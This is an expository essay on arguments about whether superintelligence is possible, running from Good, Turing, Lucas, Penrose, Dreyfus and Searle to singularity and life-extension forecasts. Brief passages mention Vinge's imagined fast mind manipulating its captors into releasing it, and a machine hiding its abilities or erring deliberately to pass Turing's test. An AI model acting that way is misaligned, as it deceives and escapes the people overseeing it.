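# Can smarter-than-human intelligence be built? A central dispute in criticism of the singularity

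## What is claimed, and what a critic of feasibility denies

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history. In most versions it results from building machines more intelligent than people, though in some it is simply technical progress too fast for anyone to follow. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, and was popularized by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It has always had critics. Some dispute the dates that enthusiasts give, and others doubt that progress could ever be as fast as the word suggests. A more basic objection is that nobody could build a smarter-than-human machine at all, which would make any predicted date for one wrong. People often confuse these objections, partly because different writers have used the main terms to mean different things.

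### Human-level AI and superintelligence

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers opens his analysis in *The Singularity* (2010) with this passage. It contains a definition and a prediction, and a reader can accept the definition without the prediction. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, a statement Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). No one did, which counts against Good's timing but leaves open whether the machine can exist.

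The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", among them scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that beats only the average person therefore does not qualify, and neither does one that beats everyone at a single task, such as AlphaGo, which defeated the world's leading players of the board game Go. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would be made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it would be conscious. Chalmers takes a similar approach and, for the purposes of the argument, measures intelligence wholly by behaviour. A critic can therefore hold that no machine could be conscious without denying that superintelligence in this sense is possible.

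Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is the usual step before smarter-than-human intelligence. It means a system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, so the threshold depends on which people are chosen for comparison. Chalmers uses the average human as the threshold for human-level AI and sets a second threshold just above the most intelligent human. He reserves "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Real systems are also uneven across tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes current models as "jagged", with strengths in mathematics, reading and writing but weak long-term memory. Because of this unevenness, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect the first human-level AI to be already superhuman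 at many tasks.

Genewein and colleagues, at the AI company Google DeepMind, set the strictest standard. Their human-level AI performs like the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years. It must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology available in 2010, because people with unlimited tools could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. They note that a machine at expert level in everything, and no higher, would fall between their two definitions.

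Because these standards differ, showing that no machine could out-think an entire research field would refute the DeepMind version without ruling out Good's ultraintelligent machine. Most of the literature uses a sense close to Bostrom's, in which a superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all cognitive domains.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, distinguished three ways a mind could be "super". *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of a reading group on the book, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

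A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Vinge's example is a prisoner locked at home, with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the captors' time. Vinge supposed that, over some years of thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release.

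A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together achieve what no single one could. It does best on tasks that split into parts. Ten thousand competent translators could translate a library of ten thousand books in about the time it takes to translate one. It does much less well on other tasks. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet, for instance, will find it only a little sooner than one person would. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. The scientific community cannot hold a conversation, for example. The later category includes groups, but according to *Collective superintelligence*, an EA Forum reference entry based on the book, they must vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. No existing firm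 comes close to meeting this standard.

The hardest form to picture is superior quality of thought, the ability to do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog experience. People differ from dogs in more than speed, and a quality superintelligence would surpass people in a comparable way.

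Bostrom thought that any one of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. The differences are still useful to a critic. Someone who suspects that human thought is already the highest kind there is objects to quality superintelligence, but has not yet given a reason why a human-like mind could not run faster or in greater numbers.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

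The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge, who quotes a colleague's recollection of the remark, thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, whether it arose in a computer, a large network, people closely joined to machines, or biologically improved brains.

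By 2007 the term "singularity" had acquired more uses. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted them into three schools in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had helped to found. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and an ambitious "strong" one.

The first school, accelerating change, is Kurzweil's. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change also follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

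Yudkowsky called Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer sees nothing. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong form holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is that a person must play chess at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move, and likewise must be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to foresee what it would do.

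The remaining meaning is Good's intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that smarter minds can design still smarter ones, creating a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and ability surges until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This forecast assumes that the period after that arrival is predictable, which contradicts the strong event horizon claim. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace once faster minds are in charge, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. An argument against Kurzweil's curves therefore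 does not count against Good's loop, and may even support it.

Later philosophers have mostly used "singularity" to mean the loop Good described. Chalmers uses it for an explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adds to the definition that the explosion causes a discontinuity in history, after which the human future depends largely on how people deal with artificial agents. People outside philosophy still use the word loosely. Several heads of technology companies used it in 2026 to describe the present or the near future, and Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, found that they used it for different positions.

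### Five claims that come bundled together

Writers who announce a singularity are usually asserting several things at once. It helps to pull apart five of them:

1. Superintelligence is possible in principle. Logic, mathematics and physics do not rule it out.
2. Superintelligence is achievable in practice. People could obtain the methods, data, energy and time to build it.
3. It will come soon, by a stated year or within a stated span.
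4. It will come explosively, through a rapid loop of self-improvement.
5. It will bring particular benefits, such as an end to disease or much longer lives.

Anyone who claims that superintelligence will come soon, or explosively, or with a cure for ageing, must also accept that it is possible, but it could be possible without any of those claims being true. If it arrived slowly after two centuries of ordinary research, the first two claims would be true and the next two false. Chalmers defends the idea, but in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Someone can also take superintelligence seriously without assuming it would bring particular benefits. Genewein and colleagues map four routes to it but say it is not certain that it could cure ageing or upload human brains.

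A well-known example is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011), in which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in MIT Technology Review to Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers must either understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of brain science, which Allen and Greaves did not expect.

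If Allen and Greaves were right at every step, their argument shows that 2045 is too early. It doesn't show that 2145 is too early, let alone that superintelligence is impossible, because an argument about how fast brain science is advancing assumes that it is advancing. They supposed that a singularity of this kind "might one day occur", but thought it a very long way off. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar concession in the blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, allowing that superintelligent AI and even eternal life could arrive within a century, while thinking both less likely than enthusiasts suppose.

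Thorstad, a more recent and stricter case, argues against the intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level, and he says outright that his reasons for doubt do not make the singularity physically impossible. He notes that earlier critics mostly either questioned the notion of general intelligence or denied that machines will reach the human level soon. The first objection can bear directly on feasibility, since a quantity that does not exist cannot increase. The second may not, if the critic means only that human-level machines are a long way off.

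A critic of feasibility has to deny one of the first two claims on the list. Denying possibility in principle means claiming that some law or theorem rules out smarter-than-human intelligence, however much money or time builders have. Denying achievability in practice is a weaker and less definite position. The critic has to name something that builders lack and give a reason to think they will go on lacking it, because without that reason the objection is only about when such intelligence will be built.

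Predictions that people will choose not to build smarter-than-human intelligence are also separate from the claim that it can't be built. Chalmers sets aside as "defeaters" whatever would keep intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. A treaty that halted the research could keep superintelligence from ever arriving, but the signatories would have little reason to sign it unless they thought the research could succeed.

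### Why the first claim matters

The gravest warnings about AI assume that smarter-than-human intelligence can be built. Bostrom (2009) observed in *Superintelligence*, a short essay, that humanity dominates the Earth because of its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, and the warnings concern what happens when something else has the better brain. Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race as a possible result. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that some authors now think extinction is the likely outcome of building superintelligent machines that improve themselves and pursue their own goals. These warnings do not apply if smarter-than-human machines cannot be built, although weaker systems could still do a great deal of harm. Even if they can be built, the warnings depend on further premises about what goals the machines would have and whether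 people could control them.

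## Whether a machine can think at all, 1950 to 1989

Philosophers and mathematicians were arguing about whether a machine could think before many of them took superintelligence seriously. Most writers define superintelligence by what a system can do, so an argument from this period that machines cannot think can be sound without ruling out a smarter-than-human machine.

### Turing's game and the objections to it

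In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a store of about a billion binary digits would play so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly.

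Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person, which is not quite the same as whether it is intelligent. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low. A machine that added instantly and correctly would be recognized as a machine, so Turing expected a well-programmed one to make mistakes on purpose. He also accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose. A machine far more able than any human could therefore fail the game unless it hid its abilities.

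Turing spent much of the paper answering objections. One came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same standard, no one could be sure that anyone else thinks, yet people get by with "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined questioning the machine about the wording of its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student, and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss good answers as an easy trick. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before finding out how well a machine could play the imitation game.

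Ada Lovelace raised an older objection in the 1840s. She held that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered partly from experience, since machines often surprised him. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it, when in fact working out the consequences can be most of the work.

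Turing's better answer was that a machine could learn. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate about sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could play the imitation game. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, one like a child's mind, and educating it with rewards, punishments and instructions. The machine's teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. Lovelace's limit fits a machine whose makers plan every step in advance, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a machine that learns this way.

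Turing also listed things people said no machine would ever do, such as learn from experience, have a sense of humour, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had met, most of which had one narrow purpose and very little memory. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

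### The Gödel argument

Turing was slower to dismiss an objection from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that generate proofs mechanically. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved that statement, it would contradict itself. The statement is therefore true, but the system cannot prove it.

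Turing had proved a similar result about computers. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, there are questions about the behaviour of machines that it will either answer wrongly or never answer. His short reply to the objection was that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, tried to show that people do escape them. His argument has four steps:

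1. A machine has a definite set of operations and starting assumptions. Anyone with enough time and paper could write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, and whatever the machine can produce as true would be a theorem of that system.
2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel statement, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true.
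4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. The same holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of a human mind.

An obvious reply is that engineers could add the missing statement to the first machine's axioms, and the new machine would produce it at once. Lucas answered that the new machine would have a Gödel statement of its own, even if the engineers built in a routine for adding Gödel statements without end. Turing had already remarked that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them, and that some other machine may be cleverer still. Lucas thought this beside the point, because the question was not "whether machines or minds are superior, but whether they are the same". He argued that anyone who believes the mind is a machine must be able to specify a single machine that does everything a mind does, and he would then point to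 that machine's Gödel statement.

A more damaging reply concerns step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove that conditional too. To outdo the machine, a person must also know that the machine is consistent, and nobody has a reliable way of knowing this for a system complicated enough to model a mind. Gödel's second theorem also shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if human minds are such systems, people cannot prove theirs either.

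Lucas replied that people may reasonably assume they are consistent. They make mistakes but withdraw them when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. He also thought that a mind could support its consistency with informal arguments from outside any one system. This defence seems weaker than step 3 requires. Lucas mentions naive set theory, which looked like common sense until logicians found contradictions in it. People who feel sure that their reasoning is consistent can be wrong, and a machine could hold the same fallible belief about itself without proving it.

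Other critics applied the argument to Lucas himself. Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", a version of which appears in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), yet nobody concludes that everyone else has a higher kind of mind. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, likened his proof to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 for the more modest conclusion that if a person is a machine, that person cannot know which machine they are. In his retrospect on the debate, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas still presented the argument as an answer to Turing.

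The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), applying it to mathematicians as a community. Mathematicians can convince one another, so if they judge truth by an algorithm, they presumably all use equivalent ones. If they knew that algorithm to be sound, they could construct its Gödel statement and see that it is true, though the algorithm itself could not establish this. Penrose doubted that the algorithm could be too obscure for anyone to recognise as sound, since mathematicians build proofs out of steps that others can check. He concluded that mathematical insight is not a computation, and speculated that the brain uses undiscovered physics, linking quantum theory and gravity, that no computer can simulate.

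The problem of consistency applies here too. Evolution and schooling could have given mathematicians a method that works very well but is occasionally wrong, and that nobody can write down. Checking the steps of a finished proof also differs from certifying the brain process that found it. Critics of the physics have objected that quantum states in a brain would break down too quickly to affect how neurons fire.

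If the argument does work, no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as people, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. But a machine can lack one human ability and be far better at the rest. The textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the related point that nobody has to be able to prove everything to be intelligent. Lucas himself expected machines to outdo people in many things, perhaps in nearly all respects, and admitted that the question they cannot answer is "niggling, even trivial".

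### Dreyfus on skill and common sense

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, started from how well machines actually performed, which plays no part in the Gödel argument. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and spent centuries expecting to make gold.

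He had some easy targets. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In October 1960 the chess program Simon had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

Missed dates are weak evidence about what is possible, but Dreyfus also had a deeper argument about how people think. Something about the whole position draws a good chess player's attention to one part of the board, and the player then starts counting out moves, without examining every piece in turn. People understand language in a similar way. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation, in which a boy is looking for his toy box and "the box was in the pen". Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know roughly how big boxes and writing pens are.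 Bar-Hillel thought it was hopeless to try to give a computer all the facts of this kind that it might need.

A long list would not be enough either. A bet on a horse race usually depends on the horse's age, its past results and its jockey. But in one race it may matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program that checked every possible factor would never finish, and one that ignored most of them would sometimes miss the deciding one. If programmers add rules for picking out the relevant facts, the program needs further rules for when to apply those. In his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus went on to attack the assumptions he saw behind AI, including that the mind works by applying rules to bits of information and that people could put all their knowledge into that form.

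Turing had considered an argument of this sort and agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. Even traffic lights might show red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works whether or not the person knows them. One such law is that people squeak when pinched. The absence of complete rules doesn't show that there are no complete laws, and a machine could in principle run on the laws.

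Dreyfus conceded that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it by solving the equations. He thought this hopeless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and even the simplest would take far too long to solve. In the long run, he hoped for new, non-digital machines. His claim was therefore that digital computers could not achieve human-like intelligence in practice, and most of his reasons concerned programs that search through explicit possibilities or apply explicit rules.

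A system that learns need not work that way. In a later essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the Dreyfus brothers contrasted the symbolic programs of Newell and Simon with the work of Frank Rosenblatt, whose "perceptron" of the 1950s was a simple network of artificial neurons. Rosenblatt reasoned that intelligent behaviour is hard to specify, so researchers should build something that acquires it from examples. Nobody has to write down the rule such a network ends up following, and its inner parts need not match any feature a person would recognise. Research on neural networks had nearly died out by 1970, partly because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that single-layer perceptrons could not perform certain tasks in practice. Many researchers wrongly assumed that the result also applied to networks with more layers.

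Part of Dreyfus's case does apply to learning systems. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown", the word might mean the colour, the shape or the table itself. Dreyfus argued that a child can tell which is meant only by sharing some of the teacher's goals and interests, so appealing to learning would not avoid the problem. The brothers later doubted that a network without a human-like body and human needs would generalise as people do. Modern language models have neither, yet they learned to handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's largely from text, which is evidence against the stronger versions of this claim.

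Dreyfus's contemporaries responded to him harshly. Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, disputed his charges against Simon in detail, and in 1967 a program written at MIT beat Dreyfus at chess. Later results have supported his account of human skill more than his forecast. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisited the areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation and found that neural networks now outperformed people at game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not at problem solving. AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems have since weakened that exception. Deep Blue won at chess mainly through brute calculation, which Dreyfus had thought unpromising. But AlphaGo Zero, a later program for Go, uses pattern recognition to judge positions, as Wollowski notes, and this is closer to what Dreyfus believed good players do.

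### Searle's Chinese Room

By the late 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had programs that answered questions about simple stories. Such a program could infer that a man had not eaten his hamburger if the story said that it arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story. Searle (1980) used a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* to argue that it does not.

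John Searle, an American philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside regard the symbols they pass in as stories and questions, and the ones he hands back as answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax, which is a set of rules about form, but no semantics, which is meaning.

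Several replies were already circulating, and Searle answered them in the paper. According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders can insist that his head now contains a second system, distinct from the English speaker. Searle said that this assumes what it needs to prove, but he also assumes that whatever understands Chinese would have to be the man or something the man is aware of.

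Another group proposed simulating each nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man working a set of water pipes and valves, with one connection for every synapse, and saw no understanding there either. He thought such a simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, just as a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Others suggested that future engineers might build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has. Searle did not object. He thought that a machine could certainly think, since brains are machines, and that people might one day build a thinking machine from other materials.

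The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the argument's target as functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do rather than by what they are made of. Searle was attacking the claim that the right program really is a mind, which he called "strong AI". The term causes confusion because people also use it for a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a person, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does in its entry on Lucas and Penrose. In the paper, he did not object to "weak AI", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains as the view that computers only simulate thought but are still useful for studying it.

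The Chinese Room's answers are perfect, which matters a good deal for superintelligence. Although simulated rain is not wet, a proof that a computer finds without understanding it is still a proof, and a mathematician can check it and use it. Some writers nevertheless treat the Chinese Room as showing a limit on what machines can do. For example, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) draws on it in arguing that present neural networks cannot become human-level AI at any scale.

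### What it would take to block superintelligence

Searle's conclusion would support Bui's only if a large part of intellectual work were impossible without understanding. Jefferson's objection would need a similar premise about feeling. Neither Searle nor Jefferson supplied such a premise, and Searle's example assumes that a program can answer questions in Chinese without understanding them. Someone who fully accepts the Chinese Room argument should expect a superintelligent program to understand nothing, but the argument gives them no reason to think that nobody could build one.

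Lovelace's objection works only if a machine can never become better at a task than the people who made it. This was already doubtful by the 1960s. Arthur Samuel was an engineer and no match for a checkers champion, but Dreyfus reports that Samuel's checkers program, after several improvements that included learning, beat a former Connecticut champion.

To rule out smarter-than-human intelligence, the Gödel argument would have to establish a weakness well beyond specially constructed statements, since a system can greatly exceed the best human minds in virtually all domains and still have a gap in one. It would also have to cover everything people might build, and Lucas allowed an exception. If a machine became too complex to predict even in principle, and it got its Gödel question right, he would say that its makers had created a mind and would no longer call it a machine. Penrose's version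 also leaves room for an exception, because if brains use unknown physics, engineers who came to understand that physics might use it too.

Dreyfus came closest, because he named something that the builders of his day lacked and gave a reason to think they would continue to lack it. But he needed to show that people cannot get skill and common sense into a digital computer by any practical route. He made it plausible only that they cannot do it by writing everything down, and when he wrote, Rosenblatt's perceptron had already suggested that a machine might learn instead. Some later critics, arguing from complex systems and computational complexity, have tried to rule out learning as well.

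## Life extension joined to the singularity and separated from it, 1993 to 2026

Many people first heard of superintelligence alongside a promise that they might not have to die. Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing enough for people to live far beyond the current maximum of 122 years, the age at which Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997. Because the same writers often predicted both superintelligence and radical life extension, critics often rejected the two together, and arguments against one have been mistaken for arguments against the other.

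### From Vinge's hope to Kurzweil's plan

Immortality has only a small part in Vinge's 1993 essay, which launched the modern singularity movement. Near the end, he asked what would happen if humanity got everything it hoped for. People might live as long as they could make the universe last, but he saw a problem even then. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would be more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person, and one that did grow might have little fellow feeling for the mind it had started as.

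Kurzweil set out a schedule for this hope in *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), written with the physician Terry Grossman, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The central promise of their later manual, *Transcend* (2009), quoted in a New York Review of Books review, is that readers can "live long enough to live forever". Diet, exercise, supplements and blood tests are supposed to give them extra decades of health, until biotechnology can slow or reverse ageing. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would then make the remaining repairs. Later, people would merge with machine intelligence and keep their minds as software. Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, when he would be 97.

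Not every stage of this plan needs superintelligence. Kurzweil accepted that biotechnology might already have reversed ageing by the time the robots arrived. But he expected the later stages to come from an explosion of knowledge driven by machines, so he linked his prediction of life extension to his prediction of the singularity.

In 2024 Kurzweil still expected the singularity by 2045, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. He also thought people would start to reach "longevity escape velocity" within the decade, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to their remaining life expectancy each year. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about him, reports that he expected people who look after themselves to reach that point in 2029.

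The chapter also records Kurzweil's 2009 prediction that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. No such treatment exists. His forecasts about machines have been more accurate. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat a human at chess by 2000, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The missed date for rejuvenation is a reason to distrust his medical forecasts, but it is weak evidence about his forecasts for AI.

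### Critics who attacked both at once

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the singularity in 2008. Its opening editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people then alive would live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." It then complained of wild extrapolation, a flawed grasp of neuroscience and physiology, and predicted dates soon enough for the forecasters to hope to live forever themselves.

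Most of this is aimed at the promise of immortality, and the editorial is not an argument against superintelligence. The writer was nearly as confident about machines as Kurzweil, calling the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and predicting that engineers would eventually re-create everything it does, including consciousness. The writer also noted that a date 400 years away would be no use to anybody afraid of dying, and that some versions of the singularity leave out everlasting life.

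The science journalist John Horgan went further in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* (2010), writing that all the predictions "entail superintelligence and immortality". Good's loop of machines designing better machines does not entail immortality. Most of Horgan's evidence came from medicine. Ten years after scientists announced a first draft of the human genome, patients had seen little benefit from it. Several new cancer drugs and a long series of Alzheimer's treatments had failed.

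One of Horgan's points did concern the brain. Kurzweil had argued that the brain's design must fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that people can handle that much complexity. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding more complexity. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon copy a brain, but it counts against superintelligence only if builders have to copy one, and the makers of today's language models did not have to. The failed drugs have no bearing on machine intelligence.

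### Are the dates wishful thinking?

Before the IEEE Spectrum editorial, Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, also suspected that believers had picked their dates to suit themselves, and she tried to show it in a 1993 talk. She listed people who had publicly predicted that humans would download their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Maes did not keep the data, but according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case.

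Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, took up the idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. His "Maes-Garreau law" holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find and, assuming that each predictor would live to 100, found that half fell within the predictor's lifetime.

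That is weak support for the law, since half is not most and 100 years is a generous allowance. A thirty-year-old can also satisfy the law by predicting something forty years ahead, without hoping that it will save them. Maes reported the more interesting version, in which people choose a date just before they expect to die.

Armstrong and Sotala tested this version in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 predictions about AI in their database, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. In 55 cases they could estimate when the predictor was likely to die, and they calculated the gap between that year and the predicted one. If the law held, the gaps would cluster around zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, were within five years of zero. As a rough comparison, if the gaps had been spread evenly over the sixty-year range they plotted, about 17 per cent would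 have been that close.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another check on a later version of the same data. If people expected AI to arrive just in time for them, older people would predict shorter waits, so age and predicted waiting time would show a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the two researchers had misread a column in the database. They thought it recorded whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded how each prediction was reached. Their finding that experts and non-experts make much the same predictions therefore has no basis. The test of lifetimes does not depend on that column. Armstrong's corrected count does suggest a different habit, because 36 per cent of all the predictions put AI between 10 and 25 years away. One explanation is that a date in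 this range makes the predictor's work look relevant but is too distant to embarrass anyone soon.

AI Impacts qualifies this by noting that human-level AI would not in itself save anybody from death, whereas downloading a mind might, so wishes could still be shaping predictions about downloading. Kurzweil openly traces his interest in future technology to the loss of his father, who died of a heart attack at 57, when Kurzweil was 22. Kelly's later essay *Thinkism* describes Kurzweil taking 250 pills a day to reach 2045. The philosophical essay *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* (2025) treats such regimes as a way of making one's own lifetime fit the timetable of science, and sees this as a consolation for people who still expect to die if the technology is late.

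Even a proven motive would not make a prediction false, just as a patient's wish for a drug to work does not stop it from working. Motives matter when a forecast rests mostly on the forecaster's judgement, because others then have to decide how far to trust it. They are a reason to be less confident in the 2045 date, but they have no bearing on whether smarter-than-human intelligence can be built. The charge is also hard to apply to researchers who expect superintelligence soon and think it may kill them.

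### Mind uploading and the question of who survives

Life extension and the singularity overlap in mind uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Researchers call this whole brain emulation when they discuss it as a route to AI. If it worked, engineers could produce a speed superintelligence by running the model faster than a living brain, or a collective superintelligence by running many copies. Kurzweil hopes that the person scanned would also go on living for as long as somebody maintained the files.

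The second result, life extension, requires the emulation to be the same person whose brain was scanned. The first result does not depend on this, because an emulated physicist would be useful to physics either way.

Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern. The matter in a living body is always changing, he argues, and nobody thinks this turns people into someone else. He compares the mind to a picture file, which looks the same on a floppy disk and a memory stick. He grants that nobody yet knows how closely a model would have to follow the brain, and he expects it to take a couple of decades of research to find out.

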